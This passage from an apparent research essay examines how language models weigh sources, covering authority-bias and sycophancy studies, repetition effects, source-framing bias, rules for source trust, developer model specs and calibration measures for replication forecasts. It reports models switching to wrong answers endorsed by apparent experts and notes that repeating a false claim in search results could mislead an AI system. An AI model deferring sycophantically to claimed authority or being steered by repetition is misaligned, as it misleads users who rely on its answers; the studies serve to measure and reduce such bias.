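| Board-certified physician | −35.6 points | +38.1 points |

A wrong endorsement from a physician left the model with 18.7% of its answers correct, and also made it more confident. Oddly, a first-year student's endorsement of the *right* answer lowered accuracy. (The paper's text calls this effect near zero, but its table gives the figure above.)

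The pattern was less consistent in other models. Some scored close to chance without an endorsement, and Qwen 2.5 14B scored 18.5 points higher on algebra when a high-school student endorsed a wrong answer. Adding a line can evidently change how a model handles a question, regardless of what the line says.

Mammen and colleagues call this pattern authority bias. To reduce it, they compared the models' internal activations for answers written in an expert's style with those for answers in a beginner's style, then subtracted the difference while the model worked. This brought accuracy back toward normal when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. But physicians are right more often than first-year students, so a model should follow them more. The researchers knew which endorsements were wrong, but the models didn't have that information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy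 a Form of In-Context Updating?* that we should judge a change of answer by the evidence available to the model at the time.

Bayes' rule shows how much a source's reliability should matter. Suppose a question has ten options, and a source that makes a mistake is equally likely to name any of the nine wrong ones. If the source is right 90% of the time, it names a given option with probability 0.9 when that option is right, and 0.1 ÷ 9, or about 0.011, when another option is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 81. The ratio is 9 for a source that is right 50% of the time and 2.25 for one that is right 20% of the time. A model that gives its own answer a 60% chance and the source's answer 5% should switch to the source's answer if the source is right 90% of the time, since 5 × 81 is more than 60. It should keep its own answer with the other two sources.

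Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested these three levels of reliability in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without a hint, and recorded how often the model switched to the wrong option the source had named.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
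| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude correctly followed the more reliable source more often. Whether Gemma changed its answers too often depends on its confidence in its first answers, which the study didn't measure. Qwen was clearly wrong to follow a usually mistaken source as often as a usually correct one.

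Across the four models, hints with the words "a subject expert" led to a switch in 41.1% of cases, compared with 12.5% for "most people who saw this question". The models answered only about half of the questions correctly without a hint, so some of the answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses.

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested how four models answered yes-or-no questions after reading that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. When nine experts were wrong about a reading passage, the models followed them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% for nine language models. On moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about as much influence as language models. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the models rarely changed their original answer, but when they did, they switched to the expert's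 answer 81% to 95% of the time.

Bajaj and Tiganj made each group right only half the time, so its answer carried no information. But the models received one prompt at a time and had no evidence of this. If nine independent experts are each right 80% of the time, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4⁹, or about 262,000, so a model that took the prompt literally should nearly always have followed them. The best reasons not to follow them are that the experts may have copied each other or may never have been asked. The second reason matters because Shapira and colleagues found that a user who merely reported a lookup tool's answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool itself did.

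Newer models also respond to credibility. Shapira and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models, and all four followed wrong answers more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. In a further test, half the suggestions corrected a mistake the model had made. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of suggestions from users and 98% of those from trustworthy sources, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus is much harder to mislead, but it also rejects many good corrections, which a test using only wrong suggestions would have missed, rating Opus the better model.

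### When repetition beats credibility

A model that already knows the answer may ignore the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) therefore asked 13 open models about invented people, places and products. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to say which was right. The sources were invented too. If a model gave one table a 50% chance of being right without sources and 60% with them, its preference for that table's source was 10 percentage points.

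Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which sources were more credible, the answers contradicted the models' behavior in 38 of 195 comparisons.

Repetition could overturn the preference for institutions. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

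- Two users each posted the same table, and it appeared twice. Probabilities moved by an average of 33.9 points compared with a single post.
- The same two users shared one table, which appeared once. Probabilities moved by 6.2 points.
- One user's table appeared twice. Probabilities moved by 30.0 points.

The first two prompts give the same evidence that two people agree, but the effect mostly disappeared when the table appeared only once. In the third prompt, the second copy adds no evidence, like the guru's follower in Goldman's proof, but it had almost as much effect as a second person. Someone who wants to mislead an AI system may therefore not need a credible source if the same false statement appears several times in the system's search results.

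Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with or without the repetition. They kept an unchanged copy as a "teacher" and trained a "student" to reduce

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

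where D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalizes it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

The student was trained with only newspapers and private individuals as sources, but with an added instruction to consider credibility, it also did better on government and social media sources. When a table with no source appeared twice against a government table, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates would have worked just as well in their simple setting, though it is harder when real documents say the same thing in different words.

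The method trains the student to match the teacher's preferences, whether or not they are justified. If the original model trusted government agencies too much, the student learns to do the same. The method fixes one clear mistake, counting the same evidence twice, but does not determine how much trust each source deserves.

### When an author's identity changes the question

A source label can also affect a model's judgment for reasons unrelated to credibility. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on controversial topics, then rate their agreement with each one. The models rated every statement both with no author named and under nine attributions, including "a person from China" and "an LLM".

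When statements had no named author, average agreement was above 90%. It fell when they were attributed to a person from China, most of all in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. Attributing a statement to a human or a language model changed average agreement by less than a point.

DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. Germani and Spitale think the models were judging whether the statement matched the views they expected from such a person. If so, the models were no longer answering the question,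 because whether Taiwan should be sovereign doesn't depend on whether a Chinese person would say so.

The study measures agreement with opinions, so it can't show whether the labels made the models less accurate. But it shows that a drop in agreement may not mean a drop in trust, which could also be true in other tests that swap labels. For example, a model might reject a finding about galaxies in a medical journal because the combination is unusual, even if it rates the journal as reliable.

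### Why prestige affects choices more than beliefs

Jinadu and colleagues had three small models pick one paper out of ten, and venue affected the choice more than any of the other four prestige signals. In AuthorityBench, where models judged a single claim, the venue's prestige made almost no difference. The two experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain the contrast.

The most obvious explanation is that Jinadu and colleagues' models compared papers side by side. Studies of models that grade written answers support it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models' average scores for a pair of answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, but the models still picked winners when they had to choose. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features reversed about 35% of side-by-side preferences but only 9% of separate scores. Neither study tested the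 effect of publication venue.

Side-by-side comparison can't be the whole explanation, because prestige can also have a large effect when models score things separately. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026), four models scored applicants for jobs, loans and grants one at a time. Applicants who had published in Nature scored 1.9 points higher out of 10 than otherwise identical applicants who had published in an obscure journal. (Leyva-Vázquez edits the obscure journal, and the study would be stronger with several journals at each level.) But the models were judging people, and because Nature is difficult to get into, publishing there may be better evidence of a researcher's ability than of a particular claim's truth.

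Another possible explanation is that AuthorityBench tested prestige with fabricated citations. If a model detects that a citation may be fake, the journal's quality gives it little reason to accept the claim. But Jinadu and colleagues' swapped labels were also false, and they still changed the models' choices. A fair test would compare prestige tiers using real papers that support the claims.

A test with real news outlets also found little effect. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models for a number, told them that one of 132 outlets had given a different one, and asked again. How much the models changed their answers barely correlated with the outlet's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). The results were similar when the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the outlet gave that number,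 so doubts about the attribution probably don't explain the weak correlations.

A model's prior knowledge could also affect how much a source changes its confidence. In the earlier example of two journals, the name "A" had a likelihood ratio of 1.357. That would raise a model's confidence from 50% to 58% if it knew nothing about the claim, but 95% confidence would rise only to 96%. Many AuthorityBench claims come from exam questions whose answers a model may know, whereas a new paper's findings are usually unfamiliar. Schuster and colleagues removed prior knowledge and found clear preferences between types of source, but they didn't test academic journals. Ashkinaze and colleagues included questions as obscure as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984 and still found little overall effect of reliability, so prior knowledge probably isn't a complete explanation either.

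The last explanation is that models use what they know about sources only when the prompt draws attention to it. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each outlet's reliability first, the ratings correlated moderately with established ones (0.41), and the models' later changes followed their own ratings fairly well (0.46). Jinadu and colleagues listed h-indices and citation counts beside every venue, and the endorsement studies used words like "expert". AuthorityBench, by contrast, only named the journal in a sentence, so the model had to recall its prestige. Nobody has tested whether asking about a journal's standing first would make its prestige affect belief.

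A model may be right to treat established psychology journals nearly alike, because impact factors hardly predict which psychology findings replicate. But Ashkinaze and colleagues chose news outlets that varied widely in reliability, and the models gave the reliable ones too little credit.

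## What rule an AI system should follow

An AI system could handle sources in at least four ways. It could ignore the source and judge only the content. It could follow a fixed ranking of sources. It could use each source's track record in each field and for each type of claim. Or it could judge the content first and rely on the source only for what the system can't check. This content-first rule comes closest to calibrated source trust when the system is deciding what to believe. But no system can read everything, so it still needs track records to decide what to read.

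### Ignoring the source

The best-known objection to judging papers by their journals is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment. A group of journal editors and publishers started it at a cell biology conference in December 2012, and thousands of scientists and institutions have since signed it. The declaration recommends against using impact factors "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles" or to decide who gets a job or a grant, and recommends that committees judge the research on its own merits.

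The declaration objects to journal-level numbers, but readers can still consider other information about the source, such as an author's record or a journal's rules on sharing data. It also concerns how scientists are rewarded, and a committee with five people on its shortlist has time to read their papers.

A rule of ignoring sources requires only the document, and engineers can enforce it by removing names before the model reads anything. The rule fails when the important evidence isn't in the document, as with the patient records behind the hydroxychloroquine paper. It is also the easiest rule to exploit, since anyone can write a convincing document and keep revising it until the model accepts it.

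### Following a fixed ranking

Wikipedia's editors keep a list that looks like a fixed ranking. It sorts sources they have repeatedly argued about into categories from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means editors should normally not cite the source. They deprecated the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, in 2017.

An AI system could apply a list like this with very little computation. Anyone can inspect a published list and dispute an entry, which is much harder with a model's own judgment of a paper. But a ranking doesn't reflect what a document contains, goes out of date, and leaves out most of the sources a system will encounter. Someone can also game it by getting just one bad paper into a top-ranked journal, or by copying the journal's name, so that the paper outranks every honest one in a lower-ranked venue.

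Wikipedia's rules are more careful than a simple ranking of sources. Under its guideline on reliable sources, editors should weigh each source for the particular statement it supports. Its list of frequently discussed sources has separate entries for Fox News's coverage of politics and science and for its other reporting. A source's absence from the list means only that editors haven't discussed it enough. Preprints on arXiv count as self-published and generally unreliable, but editors may cite one by an established expert in the field.

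Wikipedia's policy against original research bars editors from adding their own analysis. Wikipedia has reason to be strict, because anyone can edit under a made-up name and two strangers could argue indefinitely about whether a trial's statistics are sound. That reason only partly applies to AI. An AI system can redo the statistics, but its users can't easily tell whether it did that well. In a field where nobody has measured how well a model reads papers, a developer could sensibly start with rules closer to Wikipedia's.

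### Using track records

To use track records, a system needs to know how many of a source's past claims somebody has tested and how many held up, ideally for each field and type of claim. Such records are scarce and usually short. A system can still use a short one if it blends it with the average for similar sources:

estimated reliability = (claims that held up + m × group average) ÷ (claims tested + m)

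Here m is how many tests the group average counts as. Suppose findings from similar journals replicate 50% of the time and m is 10. A journal with three successes in three tests then has an estimated replication rate of (3 + 5) ÷ (3 + 10), or 62%, compared with 100% from its raw record. A journal with no tests gets the group average of 50%.

This rule doesn't distinguish careful papers from careless ones in the same journal. It also penalizes journals that publish surprising claims, unless the system compares them with other journals on equally surprising claims.

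A dishonest source can build a good track record on easy claims and then use it to make a profitable lie believable. A supplement company's website, for example, could publish 500 accurate pages about vitamins and one false page about its own product. Keeping a separate record for each type of claim helps, because the accuracy of the vitamin pages is weak evidence that the company is honest about its own products.

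### Judging the content first

Medicine has a well-developed method for judging content, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The World Health Organization (WHO) and many other bodies use it to write guidelines. For each outcome, such as deaths within 28 days, a panel considers all the relevant studies together and rates the certainty of their evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment, usually starts at low.

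The panel can then lower the rating for five reasons:

- The studies have flaws that could bias them.
- Their results conflict.
- They cover different patients or treatments from the ones in question.
- The estimates are imprecise.
- Unfavorable studies have probably gone unpublished.

It can also raise the rating, for instance if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating do not include the journal's name. In June 2020, the evidence in the RECOVERY preprint would have started with a high rating. The studies behind the comment in The Lancet would have started with a low rating, which would have dropped further because they concerned other viruses. A panel could therefore have preferred the preprint's evidence without knowing where either document appeared. But none of the five reasons directly covers a fabricated trial. A panel using GRADE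 largely assumes that the data exist, and a source's record can help it judge whether they do.

A content-first rule for an AI system would have four steps:

1. Judge the evidence roughly as a GRADE panel would.
2. List what the system could not check, such as whether the data are real, whether the authors tried other analyses, and whether the system misread a technical step.
3. Find out how similar sources have done on those particular points.
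4. Adjust the confidence, without crediting the source again for anything counted in step 1.

This rule needs more information than the others, including a measure of how well the system reads papers in the field. A system that overestimates how well it reads them will give the source too little weight.

The rule also gives famous authors a reason to keep their data private, because their names count only when readers can't check the evidence. The system should therefore count missing data against a paper, especially in a field where most authors share theirs. The penalty should usually be small, because most authors whose data SCORE couldn't get were presumably honest.

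The two-journal example from earlier shows roughly how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a system sees one random paper from journal A and one from journal B, and has to pick the one more likely to replicate. Its pick would replicate 52.5% of the time if it chose at random, and 65% of the time if it could judge strength perfectly.

| Rule | Reads correctly 70% of the time | 80% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
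| Ignore the source | 57.5% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Fixed ranking or overall track record (always picks A) | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Content first, source for the rest | 60.7% | 62.4% | 63.9% |

Content first does best at every level of skill, but it never beats the next best rule by more than 2.4 points. A developer that relied only on good track records therefore wouldn't lose much accuracy on ordinary papers. A bad ranking would hurt accuracy far more. If it put B above A, the system would get 45%, worse than choosing at random. The rules differ most when the evidence is lopsided or somebody is trying to deceive the system.

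None of this helps a system choose which of 10,000 search results to open. For that, it makes sense to go by each source's track record, but also to set aside some reading time for unknown sources, because the system can't find out which of them are good without opening their papers.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and neither company has adopted a fixed ranking of sources. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also asks Claude to disagree with experts when there is good reason to. A system that always put official bodies first would violate both instructions.

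The constitution's section on honesty doesn't mention journals, preprints or citation counts, or explain how much weight expert consensus deserves. Anthropic says that separate, more specific guidelines might cover how to weigh search results by reliability, and that it may not publish all of those guidelines. Outsiders may therefore be unable to read the rule most relevant to this question.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. When views differ, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The passage doesn't define a reliable source or mention venues. Acceptance and evidence usually agree, but the passage doesn't specify which should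 take priority when they conflict.

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults, and none of the changes it lists concerns journals or preprints. The commentator Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

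Leaving venues out of such documents is reasonable, because a list of good journals would soon be out of date. But a model told to use "reliable sources" still has to identify them, and without further guidance it will probably rely on venues' reputations in its training text.

### A preprint with open data contradicts a famous paper

Suppose a famous paper with thousands of citations reports a correlation of 0.25 between two traits in 80 people, and its authors never shared their data. A new preprint by little-known researchers finds a correlation of 0.02 in 2,000 people, and its data and code are online.

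A fixed ranking would favor the famous paper. Track records would give little reason to prefer either one, because replications so far haven't shown that journal findings hold up more often than preprint findings. A system that ignored the source would favor the preprint, and so would a system that followed the content-first rule, after it ran the code and checked that both studies measured the same thing. If the preprint used one survey question where the famous paper used a careful interview, the preprint's larger sample would count for much less.

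If the studies do match, fame makes little difference. Averaging the two results by sample size gives a correlation of 0.03. Counting each person in the famous study twice, to give its journal extra weight, raises the correlation only to 0.04. Counting each of them ten times raises it to 0.09, about a third of what the famous paper reported. The preprint's data could still be invented, but so could the famous paper's, and readers have no way to check the famous paper's data for signs of it.

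### An official body's advice lags behind the evidence

In May 2020, WHO guidance advised against routine steroids for patients with COVID-19 pneumonia. The RECOVERY preprint appeared on 22 June. WHO welcomed the trial's early results that month, but did not publish guidance recommending steroids for severe and critical cases until 2 September. A system that ranked official bodies first would have given outdated advice for ten weeks.

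WHO's general track record wouldn't have solved the problem, because it mostly reflects advice based on evidence that WHO had considered, and the May guidance was written before the June trial. A system following the content-first rule would have noticed this by comparing the dates. If WHO had examined the trial and still advised against steroids, the system should have taken that advice much more seriously, since the panel might have known about harms that the preprint left out.

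Supporters of ivermectin also argued that official bodies lagged behind the evidence, and they too could point to a preprint with dramatic results. But the RECOVERY trial had registered its plan and ran in hospitals across the United Kingdom, which could have denied taking part if the claim were false. The company that supplied the ivermectin data would not name its hospitals. A system should depart from official advice only when it can give a specific reason, such as the advice predating the evidence, and when the new evidence would be hard to fake.

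Even if an AI system believes the trial, it shouldn't tell every user to take dexamethasone. The drug didn't help patients who needed no oxygen, so someone ill at home in July 2020 should not have taken it. If a user asks what the official advice is, perhaps because a hospital has to follow it, the official body is the right source even when its advice is out of date.

### An unknown author's claim that nobody can check

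Suppose an anonymous blog post says that a brand of baby formula made three infants ill. It gives no batch number, test result or hospital.

A system that ignored the source would have to go by how believable the story sounds, which is easy to fake. A fixed ranking would either put the blog at the bottom or have no entry for it. The only track record available would be the average for anonymous health posts, which nobody has measured. Under the content-first rule, the system would have little to judge in the post and little information about the source to fill the gaps, so its confidence should stay close to where it was before it read the post.

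The system should still give the post some weight. If 1 batch in 10,000 is contaminated, and such a post is 20 times as likely to appear when the batch is bad, the chance of contamination rises to about 1 in 500. The claim is still very probably false, but a parent can easily open a different brand, so the system could reasonably suggest doing that while the parent looks for a recall notice.

### What the system should tell the user

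An AI system should start its answer with the evidence and mention the source when it affects how much the user should rely on the claim. In July 2020, a good answer about steroids might have been: "A randomized trial of 6,425 hospital patients found that dexamethasone reduced deaths among those on oxygen or ventilators. Outside experts haven't reviewed it for a journal yet. WHO's guidance from May advises against steroids, but it predates this trial." A user who disagrees with the system's judgment can then see what it relied on.

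OpenAI's 2025 rule of thumb was to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. By that standard, a system should include the warning about peer review when answering a doctor who is choosing a treatment, but not in every sentence that mentions a preprint. In the same document, OpenAI told models to avoid percentages unless the user asks for them. Words are easier to read in conversation, but "probably" can mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another, so a system should be able to give a number on request.

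The system should also state what it checked. "I reran the paper's code and got the same result" should give a user far more confidence than "the abstract reports". If a journal's name changed the system's decision, it should include that in its explanation. Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its answer. The models that Jinadu and colleagues tested fell well short of this standard because they rarely mentioned venues.

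### When the user asks for highly cited work

When a user asks for famous papers, the system should sort by citations. A student may need the standard references on a topic, or a historian may want to know what researchers in a field were reading in 1990. Sorting this way is not dishonest. Anthropic similarly says that Claude can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing fortune-telling.

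The request changes which papers the system should recommend, but it doesn't make their claims more likely to be true. If the most cited paper on the list has failed a large replication, the system should include it and mention the failure. The new Model Spec takes a similar approach to users' decisions in general. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to raise considerations the user may have overlooked, but not to treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

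A harder case is when someone asks whether a treatment works and wants the answer based only on highly cited papers. The system can answer within that limit, but it should tell the user if the limit changes the conclusion. The RECOVERY preprint, for example, would not have passed this filter in its first week.

A system also shouldn't assume that users want famous papers unless they say so. OpenAI's updated rules let users ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not assume they want one based on a guess about what they want to hear. A professor and a patient who both ask for the best evidence on steroids should get the same papers, though the professor might get a more technical explanation.

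## How to measure whether trust is calibrated

A developer who tells a model to judge the content first still has to check whether it does. A label swap test shows how much a source's name changes the model's confidence, but it can't identify credentialism by itself, because some of the change may be warranted. To work out how much is warranted, researchers need to see how often each source was right about claims that somebody has since tested.

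### Subtracting the warranted change

The part of the change that the source's record doesn't support is the *excess*:

excess = (confidence under s − confidence under s′) − warranted effect of the source

In the two-journal example, a reader who judges strength correctly 80% of the time should have 70% confidence in a strong-looking study if it appeared in A and 60% if it appeared in B. If an equally skilled model has 90% confidence under A's name and 60% under B's, its confidence changes by 30 points when only 10 are warranted, an excess of 20 points. A model with 65% confidence under both names has an excess of −10 points because it ignores the journals' records, which it should use.

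The excess depends on how well the model can judge a study's strength from its text. The same 30-point change would be an excess of 30 for a model that judges perfectly, because the name adds no information, and of 15 for a model that can only guess. A model can also have an excess of zero and still be miscalibrated. If it assigns 95% under A and 85% under B, the gap is right, but both figures are 25 points too high.

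Economists have the same difficulty with hiring experiments that use identical résumés. An employer who favors one name may correctly believe that one group does better on average, may believe it wrongly, or may just dislike the other group. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2020) shows that the employer's choices alone can't separate these explanations. In its experiment, people playing employers offered Americans lower wages than Indians for answering questions, although the two groups did equally well. The employers had predicted that the Americans would do much worse, so a mistaken belief could explain the lower offers without any dislike. Once the employers saw each group's average performance, their offers moved in the right direction.

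The best-known tests of models lack the data to make this distinction. Jinadu and colleagues have no record of which papers held up. Khurana and colleagues note that their prestige tiers are experimental variables rather than definitive measures of quality, so the tiers can't show how much a model's trust should change. A researcher who did have such data could use the economists' remedy and tell the model each journal's true replication rate. If the excess change in trust shrinks, the model was mistaken about the journals; otherwise, it is probably misusing what it knows, for instance by counting the same evidence twice.

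When a prompt states how reliable a source is, Bayes' rule gives the warranted change, as it did for the ten-option questions earlier, so calibration can be checked without data on outcomes. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) takes this approach with hints on four-option questions. A hint from a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess and should change nothing, while a hint from a less accurate source should move the model away from the option it names. A Qwen model and a Gemma model moved toward the hinted option in both cases, so their entire shift at 25% was excess.

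*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares expected and observed changes in belief for evidence in general, and finds that the two correlate better in larger models. But a correlation would not detect credentialism, since it can be perfect even if every observed change is three times too large.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened:

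Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if a finding replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the finding replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Suppose four forecasters judge equal numbers of findings from journals A and B. The first always says 52.5%, the overall replication rate, and scores 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.249. The second knows only each journal's true rate and says 60% for A and 45% for B. The third can tell strong studies from weak ones and says 75% for the strong ones and 30% for the weak ones. The fourth says 90% for everything in A and 20% for everything in B. In A, the fourth forecaster scores 0.01 on the 60% of findings that replicate and 0.81 on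 the 40% that don't, for an average of 0.33. The average in B is 0.31, so the fourth forecaster's overall score is 0.320.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard formula that splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is the score, here 0.249, from always forecasting the overall replication rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed rates. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates findings that are more likely to replicate from those that are less likely to. AUC, another measure of this separation, is the chance that a finding that replicated got a higher forecast than one that failed, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

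| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | AUC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 52.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.249 |
| Journal's true rate | 0 | 0.006 | 0.58 | 0.244 |
| Study strength | 0 | 0.051 | 0.73 | 0.199 |
| 90% for A, 20% for B | 0.076 | 0.006 | 0.58 | 0.320 |

The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but hardly does better than the first, who knows nothing about any particular finding. A company could truthfully advertise a calibrated model that gives its users almost no information, so anyone who reports calibration should also report resolution or AUC. The fourth forecaster has the same AUC as the second because both rank A above B. The fourth's error is larger only because the fourth exaggerates the difference between A and B, which makes the forecasts worse than saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

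### How well people and machines forecast replications

People can forecast replications better than chance. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026), part of SCORE, compares two forecasting methods across 3,000 papers. In prediction markets, participants traded contracts tied to replication outcomes, and the price served as the forecast. In structured groups, people gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76, slightly above the 0.73 from knowing study strength perfectly in the two-journal example.

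Counting a forecast above 50% as a prediction that a finding would replicate, the markets were right for 73% of findings and the groups for 68%. (The Center for Open Science's figures of 76% and 78% are for the best-performing versions.) If these findings replicated about as often as SCORE's findings overall, giving the same answer every time would have been right about half the time. Only 37 replications were available to check the forecasts against, so the 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

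The forecasters of COVID-19 preprints did less well. Marcoci and colleagues recruited undergraduates and more experienced researchers. After discussion, the undergraduates classified 69% of claims correctly and the more experienced researchers 61%. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time, since 19 of the 29 did. Both groups' forecasts correlated only weakly with the outcomes (0.18 and 0.25), and neither correlation was statistically significant.

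Marcoci and colleagues also scored forecasts by their plain distance from the outcome, which gave both groups an accuracy of just under 0.6. Someone who said 100% for every claim would have beaten both groups with 0.66. That person's Brier score would be 0.34, much worse than the 0.23 for saying 66% every time. A test of source trust that used plain distance could likewise reward a model for overconfidence.

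Forecast accuracy varies between projects. Marcoci and colleagues report that markets were right about 73% of 103 findings in four earlier projects, but only half of 22 tests that applied established theories in new settings. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.69.

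In SCORE, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026, *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*) built three AI systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim. The systems matched the experts' judgments modestly well, but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

Newer automated methods have done better. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and key statistics such as the p-value. They could use language models or any other automated method, so the results don't show how well language models do on their own. The table combines results from the first two rounds with those in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

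| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 78% and 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 61% and 29% |

The counts use each team's best entry, which makes the teams look better than they should, since nobody could have known in advance which entry would be best. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. Always answering "yes" would have been right 52% of the time in the first round and 55% in the second. The Center thinks teams may have expected too many successes in the third round because more findings had replicated in the earlier rounds.

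The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says that models need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a practical way of evaluating research. That target is demanding, since even the forecaster who knows the strength of every study in the two-journal example scores 0.199.

A very simple statistical model can match the markets. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, forecast replications from the original studies' test statistics and the distribution of such statistics in the field. Across 70 findings, their model scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The model did better than the markets in economics, worse in the social sciences and equally well in psychology. The traders could also consider who wrote each paper and where it appeared. They may have used that information badly, but the result suggests that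 it adds little to what the statistics show.

Every score should be reported with the base rate, as one test of AI shows. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained trading programs on 402 replications and tested them on 30 SCORE findings, with and without human traders. According to a review on PREreview, the programs alone predicted that all 30 would replicate, at prices between about 0.62 and 0.76. These predictions are little more than a guess at the base rate.

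Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had models play the participants in 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best model reached an F1 of 77%, a measure that combines the share of target cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct. If the targets were successful replications, predicting that all 14 studies would replicate would score 78%. If the targets were failures, predicting that all 14 would fail would score 53%, and the model's result would be much more impressive.

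Li and colleagues asked models 3,000 prediction-market questions about current events, without letting them search. On recent questions, four Claude models from 2025 scored 0.183 to 0.192, while always predicting the base rate scored 0.216. Models have improved since, and *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a July 2026 report that they have probably matched expert human forecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench. A model that forecasts events well may still misjudge how much a journal's name indicates about a finding, which none of these tests measured.

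### A test protocol

A full test needs both outcomes and label swaps. It could work like this:

1. **Choose the claims.** Draw them at random from a defined list of papers, including some from obscure venues, and fix the criterion for a successful replication before seeing any answers. The outcomes should be unpublished, or newer than the model's training text.
2. **Hide the source.** Ask the model for the probability that a particular replication will succeed. Then ask it to name the journal, and set aside the papers it recognizes.
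3. **Show the true source.** Ask the same question again in a fresh conversation.
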